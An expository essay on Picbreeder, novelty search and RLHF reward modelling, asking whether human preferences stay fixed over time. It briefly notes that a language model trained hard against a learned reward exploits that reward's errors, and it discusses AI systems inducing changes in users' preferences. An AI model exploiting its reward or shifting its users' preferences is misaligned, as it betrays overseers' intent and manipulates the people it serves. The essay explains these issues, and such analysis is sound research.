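# Changing human taste in interactive selection, and the assumption of fixed preferences in reward modelling

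## How interactive evolution and reward modelling use human choices

Interactive evolution is a way of searching for images, sounds or designs in which a person's choices replace a scoring formula. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate in a population by formula and breeds the next population from the high scorers. This is little use when nobody can write a formula for the quality they want, such as attractiveness in a picture. In interactive evolution, the program shows the candidates to a person, the selector, who picks which ones have offspring. The standard example is Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* (2011). Other researchers have bred jazz melodies, industrial designs and police face sketches this way.

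Reward modelling also starts from people's choices among things that a program has made. Engineers collect many such choices, fit a function that gives high scores to the outputs people chose, and train an AI system to score well on that function. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and AI companies use it to turn language models into assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled reward modelling up to modern neural networks, cited Picbreeder among earlier work on optimising with human preferences.

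When people change their minds during interactive evolution, their next choices reflect the new preference and redirect the search. In reward modelling, engineers combine the old and new choices in one dataset and fit a single set of scores to both.

### A session in Picbreeder

Picbreeder opened to the public in August 2007. A user began with either random images or a picture that somebody had already published. The screen then showed 15 images. The user clicked on between one and 14 that they liked and pressed a button marked Evolve. The program mated and mutated the chosen images to produce 15 new ones, and the user picked again.

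Other controls also affected how people searched. A slider set the size of the mutations. Users could work in greyscale or colour, and could let the outlines change while the colours stayed fixed, or the reverse. If they liked none of the options, Redo bred the generation again. Back returned them to an earlier generation so that they could choose differently. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site to put AI models in the user's place. In their version, the 15 offspring always include exact copies of the parents, so the selector sees its previous choices again alongside new options.

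Once satisfied, the user selected a single image, then published and tagged it. The site kept every generation but showed visitors only the final image. Anyone else could then branch it. The program bred a first set of images from the published one, and the second user could continue in any direction without changing the original. The designers intended branching to address user fatigue. A single user of an interactive evolution program normally stops after 10 to 20 generations, which is often too few to reach anything notable. Secretan and colleagues describe a landscape that took one user 40 generations from a random start. A branch from it reached a different landscape in 14 generations because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

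The user never had to tell the program what they wanted, and the program did not build a model of the user. Each choice determined the next menu of images and affected later menus only through the chosen image's descendants.

Picbreeder stores each image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, and varies the picture by mutating the network, because shuffling pixels would give noise. For every point in the picture, the program feeds in the horizontal and vertical coordinates and the distance from the centre. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function such as a sine or a bell curve, and three outputs give the point's hue, saturation and brightness. A bell curve tends to produce mirror symmetry, as in a face, and a sine wave produces repetition, as in stripes. The networks grow by an algorithm called NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen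 introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* in 2002. NEAT starts from minimal networks, and its mutations alter the weights or add a node or a connection, so the pictures can become more elaborate over the generations. It also tags every gene with its historical origin, which lets it cross two networks of different shapes by lining up the genes they share. Most offspring look like their parents, but occasionally a small change to the network makes a large change to the picture.

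### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games without writing a reward for each task. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. The contractors could choose either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair went unused. Each comparison took three to five seconds. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

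Turning the choices into scores takes a formula that links the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Give every output a score r. The chance that a person prefers output A to output B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who wins. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the canonical reward model. In this model, each item has a single hidden strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths.

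Nobody knows the scores in advance, so engineers fit them to the recorded comparisons. The function r is a neural network that takes in an output and returns a number. For each comparison, the training program uses the current r to calculate the probability of the choice the person made. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons.

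*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of reward modelling for language models. It describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and every pair went into the Bradley-Terry penalty. Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x.

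In the last stage, the language model writes an answer, r scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score higher. The objective also penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour, because a model trained hard to raise a learned score will begin to exploit the errors in that score. No person judges the answers during this stage. The scores replace the contractors' judgements for as long as the model is trained against that version of r.

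### Where time drops out

Each comparison in the InstructGPT penalty consists of a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The formula doesn't include when the contractor made the choice or what they had read earlier that day. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the usual reward, r(x, a), with a time-indexed reward, r(x, a, t), where x is the prompt, a is the answer and t is the moment of judgment.

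Suppose one person compares the same two answers ten times in January and picks A every time, then ten times in December and picks B every time. A reward model fitted to all 20 choices estimates the probability of picking A as one half, so it gives A and B equal scores. Those are the scores it would give for someone who could not tell the answers apart, even though this person had a clear preference in each month. Son and colleagues say that a method that ignores drift treats changes in preference as noise and gives outdated choices as much weight as recent ones.

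Using r(x, a) assumes that preferences are stationary, meaning that a person gives the same item the same value whenever they judge it. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between items' values affect choices, so stationarity requires only that those differences stay the same. A person with stationary preferences can still make different choices at different times. For example, someone who chooses A over B seven times in ten, both this year and next, has stationary preferences but will often contradict their earlier choices.

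When Christiano and colleagues warn that their reward function may be non-stationary, they mean that their estimate of it changes as the program refits it to new comparisons. The estimate would change even if the person's preferences did not. Their program fits r to all the comparisons gathered so far, without giving older ones less weight. Ouyang and colleagues likewise note that engineers can collect new comparisons on the latest model and train a new reward model from them. Each new reward model may be closer to what people want at the time, but none takes time as an input.

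Some newer methods work differently but still assume fixed preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but its equations still contain an implicit reward r(x, a) that does not vary with time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry models as conventional and also covers generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The critique changes how the score is produced but does not add dates to the comparisons.

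Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the score as r(x, y | s), where s is the state of the person judging, including mood and attention. A reward model fitted to choices made in many states then approximates a mixture of the scores for those states. They note that preference datasets often keep timestamps but usually not records of what annotators saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks. They are particularly concerned that distressing work shifts what annotators reward. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not yet measured the effect.

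### Five reasons for a changed pick

A Picbreeder user might choose a spiky image in the third round and pass over a very similar one in the twelfth. This has five possible explanations, including that the user no longer likes spiky images.

The user's goal may have changed. A goal is what the user is currently trying to obtain, and it can change while their liking for particular pictures stays the same. Secretan and colleagues describe some users who set out to breed something specific, such as an insect, and others who only explore. They observe that a novel image can lead a user in an unplanned direction. With a language model, the user usually states the goal in the prompt, x. Someone who asks for a poem and then a recipe has changed x, but the reward function r can stay the same.

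Taste is how the selector would rank given items if offered them. r is supposed to capture taste, and a change in taste violates stationarity in the strict sense. The clearest evidence of such a change would come from showing the same person the same items for the same purpose on two different dates. Ordinary Picbreeder sessions seldom do this, because nearly every item offered is new each time.

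People start interactive evolution knowing little about the range of images the program can make, and their choices also change as they learn it. A user may choose a blurry insect in round three because it looks like the best available, then reject an equally good one later, after learning that the program can make sharper ones. The difference is in their estimate of what they could get by waiting.

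Tiredness and noise can alter a user's choices even when their preferences stay the same. The user's finger may slip, or their attention may run out after the fifteenth menu. Of the five sources, this is the only one the Bradley-Terry formula allows for, because it predicts probabilities rather than certainties. Christiano and colleagues added a further allowance by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since a person may slip even when one clip is far better than the other. That allowance suits errors that are equally likely in either direction. If a tired annotator drifts towards shorter answers, the error is systematic, and more data will not average it out.

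Finally, a choice may depend on the other options shown. A spiky image may stand out among 14 smooth blobs but look ordinary among 14 other spiky images. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on their scores. When engineers split a ranking of nine answers into 36 pairs, each pair enters the formula as if the other seven answers had not been shown.

Researchers do not always distinguish between the five. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a single "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects a person's evaluations. This is convenient for their mathematics, but it means that a new belief about what the program can produce and a new taste in pictures both count as a changed reward function.

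### Whose change, and what caused it

Some apparent changes in preference occur because different people are choosing. A Picbreeder lineage passes from user to user, so it can shift from faces to landscapes even if each user's taste stays the same. Preference datasets have the same problem. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a company that replaced half its annotators could see its data shift even if nobody changed their mind. Son and colleagues count a change in who answers the questions as one cause of drift. This may be reasonable for an engineer who wants a model that suits present users, since the old data are out of date either way. But researchers who want to know whether people's preferences change have to separate changes in taste from changes in who is choosing, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that datasets do not reliably record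 which annotator made which choice.

When the change is within one person, the system may or may not have caused it. Preference drift is any change over time in how a person values the same items. Someone who takes up birdwatching in June and likes pictures of birds more in July has drifted, and would have done so without Picbreeder. Induced change is drift caused by the system's own outputs, as when a user comes to like glossy symmetrical faces after seeing 200 menus of them. Carroll and colleagues define natural reward evolution as the path a person's reward function would have followed had the system done nothing, and they count a system as influencing the person if the path with the system differs from it. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the same person over the same months both with and without the system.

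Both methods also use a person's choices to shape what that person sees next. Each Picbreeder menu descends from the user's previous picks. In reward modelling, annotators sometimes compare answers from a model already trained on their earlier comparisons, so their past choices helped shape the outputs they are judging. The InstructGPT contractors did this for a small part of their data.

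## The case that changing goals make discovery possible

Kenneth Stanley, whose laboratory at the University of Central Florida built Picbreeder, thinks people find good pictures there because their goals change as they breed. He gives the example of a car he bred from an alien face. Another user had published the face, and Stanley branched it to get more alien faces. As he bred them, the eyes moved down the picture and turned into wheels, so he dropped the aliens and bred a car instead. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of slides looking back on seven years of the site, Stanley argues that he could only have found the car by not looking for it. Someone who wanted a car would never have picked an alien. He also needed the other user, who had bred the alien for their own reasons.

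Goal switching means dropping one aim for another that an unexpected result suggests. The Picbreeder team had already noted that a novel image can prompt it. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) think a person's selection criteria will probably change during a run, because people bring such broad experience to what they see. They consider this a strength because it lets a person notice something important and pursue it. Brian Woolley was Stanley's doctoral student. Stanley and another close collaborator, Joel Lehman, devised an algorithm that searches without any goal.

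They claim more generally that a creative process works by accumulating many different things that somebody found interesting, without asking where each will lead. Natural evolution produced flight and human intelligence without aiming at either. Stanley applies this to people too: "To achieve our highest goals we must be willing to abandon them." He adds that you benefit when others ignore the path you think is right, because they may make what you need for your next discovery.

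Picbreeder's records fit this account fairly well. Secretan and colleagues bred some images by picking parents at random, for about as many generations as users typically took, and the results resembled nothing familiar, so people's choices mattered. An average published image had about 151 generations behind it, from nearly ten earlier sessions in which users had worked on its ancestors. Most top-rated images did not come from top-rated parents. Top-rated images did have about four times as many top-rated children as the average image (0.37 against 0.09), but about four times as many users branched them (1.09 against 0.27), so the extra attention, rather than any advantage as starting points, could account for most of the difference.

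### Picbreeder images as fixed targets

A story about a lucky find doesn't show that someone with a fixed goal would have failed. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by setting six Picbreeder images as targets for the same algorithm that had already produced them. An inability to produce the images therefore couldn't explain a failure.

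They kept Picbreeder's code and replaced the person with a formula that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. The formula compared the grey values of the two images on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels, as well as the changes between neighbouring pixels. For a candidate's value c and the target's value t, the difference was

d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|),

which is 0 for an exact match and approaches 1 for a bad one. Averaging d over all the features gives an error, err, and the candidate's fitness was 1 − err². A perfect copy would score 1, and any score above 0.75 counted as a success.

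Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations with a population of 150, so a full run could examine 4.5 million candidates. Picbreeder users had reached the Skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images in total.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections in successful runs | Connections on Picbreeder |
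|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The Warp is the oddest failure. It had evolved on Picbreeder in five generations, and its network had fewer connections than the Eye's, yet no run came close to it. So the size of the original network can't fully explain which targets were hard.

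The networks that did reproduce Simple had nearly five times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley think this happened because the formula rewards any small patch that makes one part of the picture a better match, and each patch needs new structure. Longer runs don't fully explain the extra size. One run reached Simple after 440 generations with a network of 23 connections, and another was still failing after 30,000 generations with a network of 27.

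A bad formula might have explained all of this, so they checked whether theirs could guide a search at all. They gave the program the correct wiring for Simple, the easiest target, and had it find the five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. This rules out a bad formula as the explanation for Simple, but they did not run the check on the harder targets.

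### Stepping stones and deception

The ancestry of the Eye suggests why resemblance was such a poor guide. One user bred it in 12 generations with no explicit goal, picking each picture for its own appeal, and for about the first seven generations the pictures look nothing like an eye. They were stepping stones, intermediate results that lead to a later one without resembling it. The formula would have scored them low and bred from something slightly more eye-like instead, even if that picture led nowhere.

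Researchers call an objective deceptive when it steers a search away from the route to its own goal. For example, if a program rewards a robot in a maze for ending up closer to the exit, the robot may settle in a dead end just across a wall from the exit. To escape, it would have to move away from the exit for a while, which the program penalises.

The one run that reproduced the Eye took 4,840 generations and passed through pictures that already looked like eyes. The Skull's ancestors on Picbreeder included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley conclude that a better image-matching formula would have made the results worse, because it would have given such ancestors even lower scores.

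Some lineages are less deceptive. Secretan and colleagues show eight faces, each descended from the one before, that become steadily more elaborate and easier to recognise. Someone who wanted a face could have followed that route by picking the most face-like picture each time. The rule in Stanley's slides, "You can only find things by not looking for them", is too strong for a case like this.

### A fixed picture and a fixed taste

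The main objection to using the 2011 experiment in an argument about preferences is that nobody's preferences changed in it. It shows that a program looking for one particular picture usually fails. The person who bred the Eye may have liked the same things throughout, say bold symmetrical shapes, and picked the best example on each menu. A fixed reward function could represent that taste. Stanley's goal changed when he saw the wheels, but his taste may not have. The method that failed in the experiment also scored pictures by their resemblance to a target chosen in advance, and reward models don't normally score outputs that way.

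The experiment also changed two things at once, replacing a shifting goal with a fixed one and human judgement with a formula for comparing pixels. To separate their effects, one could ask people to breed the Skull from scratch. Woolley and Stanley say in a footnote that this is virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrive with a specific picture in mind often find Picbreeder frustrating. If so, that is good evidence for their view, but it comes from experience with the site rather than a trial.

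I'd also be wary of the way the targets came about, were it not that Woolley and Stanley raise the problem themselves.

Woolley and Stanley chose the six target pictures from among Picbreeder's successes, after the fact. The automated runs had to reproduce one exact picture, while users could stop at any picture they liked. Some user was likely to find something striking, just as somebody usually wins a lottery that any named person would almost certainly lose. Woolley and Stanley accept that the algorithm found the Skull only once and has shown no tendency to find it again. They reply that the real achievement is the steady supply of interesting pictures, including a dolphin, a penguin and a candle. That is reasonable, but it calls for a different test of whether people with a broad fixed goal, such as breeding an animal, find fewer good pictures than people who are free to switch goals.

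### People and novelty search in a maze

The algorithm that Lehman and Stanley devised, novelty search, drops the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Its score for a candidate x is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the behaviours found so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. In the maze experiments, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it ends up, and k is 15. A robot that reaches an empty corner scores well. Once many others have reached the same corner, the same behaviour scores badly.

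The rule is fixed, but the value it gives a particular item changes. If a person picks images partly for their novelty, their preferences are not stationary in the sense that reward modelling requires, even if their liking for novelty is constant. A reward function could capture these preferences only if its input included what the person had already seen.

Novelty search can search unproductively when there are too many ways to be different, and user fatigue keeps most interactive evolution sessions short. Woolley and Stanley therefore combined the two in novelty-assisted interactive evolution. The user looks at 12 robot paths and picks the promising ones. The user then chooses whether the program breeds ordinary offspring, runs novelty search from the chosen robots until it has a new set to show, or optimises them for reaching the exit.

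In *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012), six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times by combining their own choices with novelty search. On the harder maze they needed 7,481 candidates on average, against 33,320 for novelty search alone. They made about 32 choices per solution and took under seven minutes. A program that rewarded only closeness to the exit solved the harder maze in four of 30 runs. The combination of human choices and novelty search also sped up the search for ways to control a simulated octopus arm.

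Woolley and Stanley tested whether people's advantage comes from seeing the route through a maze. They gave an automated search a series of waypoints along the correct route, but it still needed 26,954 candidates on the harder maze. They suggest that people also notice subtler signs, such as a robot that makes pointless loops.

However, the users always had the same final goal of getting a robot to the exit, even if their idea of a promising next step changed. The experiment supports letting people change their selection criteria as they go, but it also shows that they can make good use of stepping stones without giving up their original aim.

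### Later attempts to reach the same pictures

Other researchers kept the fixed target pictures and changed the search. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, used quality-diversity search, which keeps a large collection of candidates that are both good and different from one another. MAP-Elites, one such algorithm, sorts candidates into niches by their features and keeps the best in each. A picture that matches the target poorly can survive if it is the best in its niche, and its offspring may become the best in another. Gaier and colleagues found that quality-diversity search far outperformed objective-based search at matching pictures that users had evolved.

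This result supports Stanley's view that a search needs to preserve stepping stones. But the target stayed fixed and no person changed their mind, so a selector with changing goals is only one way of preserving them. *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites* (Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues, 2025) defines stepping stones without reference to a human selector, as intermediate solutions that may not be optimal themselves but contribute to better final ones. Goal switching can also be automatic. *Inspiration-Triggered Search* (2016) describes a program, modelled on the behaviour of Picbreeder users, that switches between objectives in response to features of what it has just made.

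Dean and Cheney challenge the claim that a better image matcher would do worse in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*. They replaced pixel matching with LPIPS, which compares the features a trained neural network detects in two images and is closer to human judgments of similarity. Their targets were a sunrise and four Picbreeder images, including the Skull and the Butterfly. NEAT produced simple, blurry pictures with pixel matching, but with LPIPS it usually found the right general shape, though little detail.

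Dean and Cheney then added backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight in a network to reduce the error. The average score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.44 to 0.62, and to 0.71 when they also gave the networks extra inputs for drawing fine detail. Much of this gain came from better search and not just more computing, since running the original method for 6,500 generations instead of 200 raised its score only to 0.50. The copies were still imperfect, and the dolphin remained difficult throughout. Dean and Cheney also let networks grow faster than Picbreeder does, so their experiment differs from the 2011 one in more than one way, but a better measure of resemblance seems to have helped.

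### Two networks that draw the same Skull

An exact copy of the Skull is possible too. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a position paper whose authors include Lehman and Stanley, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. They first rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to match the colour of every pixel. The result looks identical to the original. Gradient descent also worked on networks that use only ReLU, a function common in deep learning, but it failed on the evolved network's original wiring.

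A network trained toward a fixed target can therefore produce the Skull. Kumar and colleagues focus instead on the network's internal structure. Every node in a CPPN outputs a picture, so they could compare how the Picbreeder network and the trained network build up the Skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't become symmetric until the final layer. The earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

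They call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network does the same job in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

Kumar and colleagues showed the difference between the two networks by varying one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the Skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture without any apparent meaning. The two networks are equally good if all you want is this Skull, but the Picbreeder one is a much better parent for breeding further skulls or faces.

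Kumar and colleagues explain this by the order in which features appeared. The Skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and they had something like a face before it became a skull, so each new feature could build on what was already there. Gradient descent optimised directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favoured learning symmetry first. Picbreeder users produced a useful order without planning it, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone could plan one by hand for more than a small part of what a large model learns.

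This is a better argument for changing goals than the 2011 failures, because it holds even when search toward a fixed target succeeds. It is less clear that the changing goals made the difference. The Picbreeder network came from NEAT, which grows networks gradually, and Kumar and colleagues say they don't yet understand how much this contributed. They point out that the same algorithm produced bloated networks in 2011 when it had a fixed target, which suggests that the style of search matters more, although a bloated network isn't necessarily fractured.

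The Skull may also be an unusually good example. Kumar and colleagues find the same contrast in the two other Picbreeder images they examine in depth, but Dean and Cheney cite earlier work by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that measured how well Picbreeder networks were organised. The dolphin scored low on modularity, hierarchy and the ability to keep its main features through mutation, although it too came from people following their interests.

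## The case for treating preferences as fixed

Economists often explain changes in a person's choices while assuming that the person's taste stayed the same. According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change, so an economist who follows them looks for something else that changed, such as a price or what the person knew. The user who bred the Eye may also have been guided by a taste that stayed the same.

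### Experience that looks like a new taste

The best-known defence of treating preferences as fixed is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They then address apparent counterexamples, including addiction, advertising and fashion.

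One of their examples is music. People who hear a lot of good music often want more of it, and the economist Alfred Marshall had put this down to a change in the listener's tastes. Stigler and Becker reply that what people value is the appreciation they get from music, which takes both time and skill:

U = U(M, Z), with M = M(t, S).

Here U is the person's overall satisfaction, M is music appreciation, Z is everything else they enjoy, t is time spent on music and S is skill at listening. Past listening raises S, so an hour of music now yields more appreciation than before. The person therefore consumes more appreciation, but the function U has stayed the same. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill "consumption capital".

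Heroin works in reverse, because the user wants euphoria and each dose reduces the euphoria from later doses. If users are reluctant to accept less euphoria as it becomes harder to produce, they take more heroin even while they get less euphoria from it. In this account, advertising changes what buyers believe a product will do for them. Fashion buyers want social distinction, which last year's jacket no longer provides.

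An experienced Picbreeder user might notice that a faint curve could become a wheel, and so pick a picture they would have ignored in their first session. This could happen without any change in their taste in finished pictures.

Stigler and Becker prefer explanations that keep tastes fixed because a change of taste can account for any behaviour after the fact, which gives economists an excuse to stop looking. But the assumptions that keep tastes fixed can be just as easy to invoke. Nobody directly observes a stock of "euphoric capital", for example. Heroin also acts on the brain, so it would be surprising if it left all of a user's basic wants unchanged. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) treats the idea that new information explains every change in preference as only one of three models, and examines how much each can explain.

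Stigler and Becker also defend a different kind of fixed preference from the one reward modelling needs. Their fixed function is defined over the appreciation a listener gets from music, whereas a reward model scores the recording itself. A listener may rate a difficult string quartet higher after practice than on first hearing, which violates the stationarity that reward modelling assumes. To keep the function fixed, engineers would have to add the listener's skill as an input, which ordinary comparison data don't include.

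### Learning what one liked all along

A second defence holds that people discover their preferences. Charles Plott, an experimental economist, called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) explains it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, people have coherent preferences, but biases can sway their choices in an unfamiliar task. With enough experience, and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect those preferences.

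If Plott's hypothesis is right, a reward model has a real, fixed target, and the newcomer who settles for a blurry insect has given poor evidence about it. If novices lean towards blurry insects, adding a thousand of their choices to a thousand expert ones pulls the scores away from the considered preference, so engineers can't safely pool all the choices. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to use experienced judges, and to run experiments that can distinguish discovering a preference from changing it.

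Sugden and three colleagues tested the hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They gave people repeated practice at risky choices with real incentives, sometimes in a market. Violations of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, often persisted. This counts against the idea that practice reliably uncovers a coherent preference, but it doesn't show that tastes change, because the experiments tested for inconsistency and not for drift over months. Plott himself accepts, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but he says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

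*The Synthesis of Preference* accepts that people often construct preferences on the spot, but argues that controlled experiments may overstate this and that many real-world preferences are stable.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's strategy on different grounds. He wrote that Plott explains choices by rationality when they look rational, and by psychology only when they don't. Kahneman compared this to a study of eyesight that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. Similarly, psychologists should explain steady preferences as well as odd ones.

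Yet Kahneman also thought that some of a person's answers are truer than others. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman recalled an informal study that asked people whether they would buy a ticket after losing the one they had, and whether they would buy one after losing its price in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often switched from no to yes on the lost-cash question. Those who answered in the opposite order said yes to both. This suggests that yes was the more settled answer. But when people gave conflicting answers to a problem framed as lives saved and then as lives lost, neither answer felt more genuine to them. So people may have a preference to discover on some questions but not on others.

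### One unchanging preference, alternating picks

Novelty search applies a fixed rule whose scores for a given item change as the search goes on. A person who gets bored can behave in much the same way. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this for recommender systems, such as a program that chooses the next song. An item loses value each time the person gets it and recovers while they get something else. Leaving out random noise, the value v of an item in round t is

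v(t) = b − λs(t), with s(t+1) = γ(s(t) + u(t)).

Here b is the item's value when fresh, s is how tired of it the person is, and λ sets how much that tiredness lowers the value. The variable u is 1 if the person got the item in that round and 0 if they didn't. The fraction γ sets how much of the tiredness carries over to the next round.

Suppose somebody chooses one of two pictures to look at in each round. Picture A is worth 10 when fresh and picture B is worth 9. For both, λ is 4 and γ is 0.5.

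| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | B |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8 | B |
| 5 | 8.75 | 6.5 | A |
| 6 | 7.38 | 7.75 | B |

After the first pick, s for picture A is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, which lowers A by 4 × 0.5 = 2 points to 8, so the person picks B. While they look at B, A recovers to 9, so they go back to it. The picks keep alternating for as long as the rounds continue, even though b, λ and γ never change.

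As with the choices from January and December, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these six picks would give A and B equal scores, even though each pick perfectly predicts the next. The scores also wouldn't show that this person likes A more when both pictures are fresh. Engineers could space comparisons out so that people judge fresh items, or record what people have seen and add it to the model.

Variety can appear here without any separate taste for variety. Leqi and colleagues prove that if every item has the same b, λ and γ, always taking the currently most valuable item cycles through all of them, and no other sequence gives a higher total. If the items differ, letting a favourite recover sometimes gives a higher total than always taking the most valuable item.

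Carroll and colleagues think it is debatable whether boredom counts as a change in preference, and give the example of not wanting breakfast straight after eating it. But an engineer who says the underlying preference stayed fixed has to separate that preference from the boredom, and current methods of learning rewards don't do this.

### Why engineers keep one target

The best case for treating preferences as fixed is practical, and engineers can make the assumption without believing it. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) say that most RLHF pipelines rest on the implicit assumption that preferences are stable and uniform enough for a single objective. They want to replace this approach but grant that it has been effective at scale. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who are also critics,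 list static preferences among the assumptions behind aligning AI with learned human rewards.

If preferences are fixed, engineers can pool data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that if every label is a noisy sample from the same underlying preference, enough labels will approximate that preference. If people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, 100 independent comparisons would estimate this with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and 10,000 would reduce the error to about 0.5. If engineers could trust only the most recent tenth of the 10,000, the error would rise to about 1.4. Real datasets seldom repeat one pair so often, but a reward model learns from related pairs in a similar way.

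Assuming fixed preferences also makes testing simpler. Engineers can hold back some comparisons and check how often the reward model predicts them correctly. If preferences may have changed, a low score could mean that the model was always poor, or that it described last year's preferences well. Training would be harder too, because a reinforcement learning run makes many small changes to the language model. If the scoring changed halfway through, later updates would undo some of the earlier ones, and engineers would struggle to tell whether poor results came from the algorithm or from the change in scoring.

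A more flexible reward model may also need more information. Sun and colleagues wanted a model that could infer a new person's preferences from a small set of examples. They proved, for a simplified transformer only, that using people's choices alone can leave an error for some people, however many examples the model is given. They solved this by also recording how long people took to answer.

Some departures from stationarity are harmless. Suppose annotators choose A 75% of the time on good days and 65% on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Pooling gives 70%, which is a fair summary. But suppose instead that a fifth of the comparisons come from exhausted annotators who choose A only 40% of the time, while the rest choose it 70% of the time. The pooled figure settles at 64%, and buying more comparisons won't move it closer to 70%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that annotators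 who share working conditions may shift together, so 10,000 of their labels would contain less information than 10,000 independent ones.

For slower changes, engineers can refit the reward model on new comparisons and treat preferences as fixed in between. How well this works depends on how fast preferences change compared with how often engineers refit. The contractors who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip gave about an hour of feedback, and their idea of a backflip was unlikely to change in that time. An assistant that people use for years is a much harder case, and Sun and colleagues describe retraining as costly and slow.

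### A fixed function that fits everything

Each theoretical defence keeps preferences fixed by adding something else that varies, such as skill, knowledge or recent exposure. If there is no limit on what can be added, no change in people's choices could contradict the claim that preferences are fixed.

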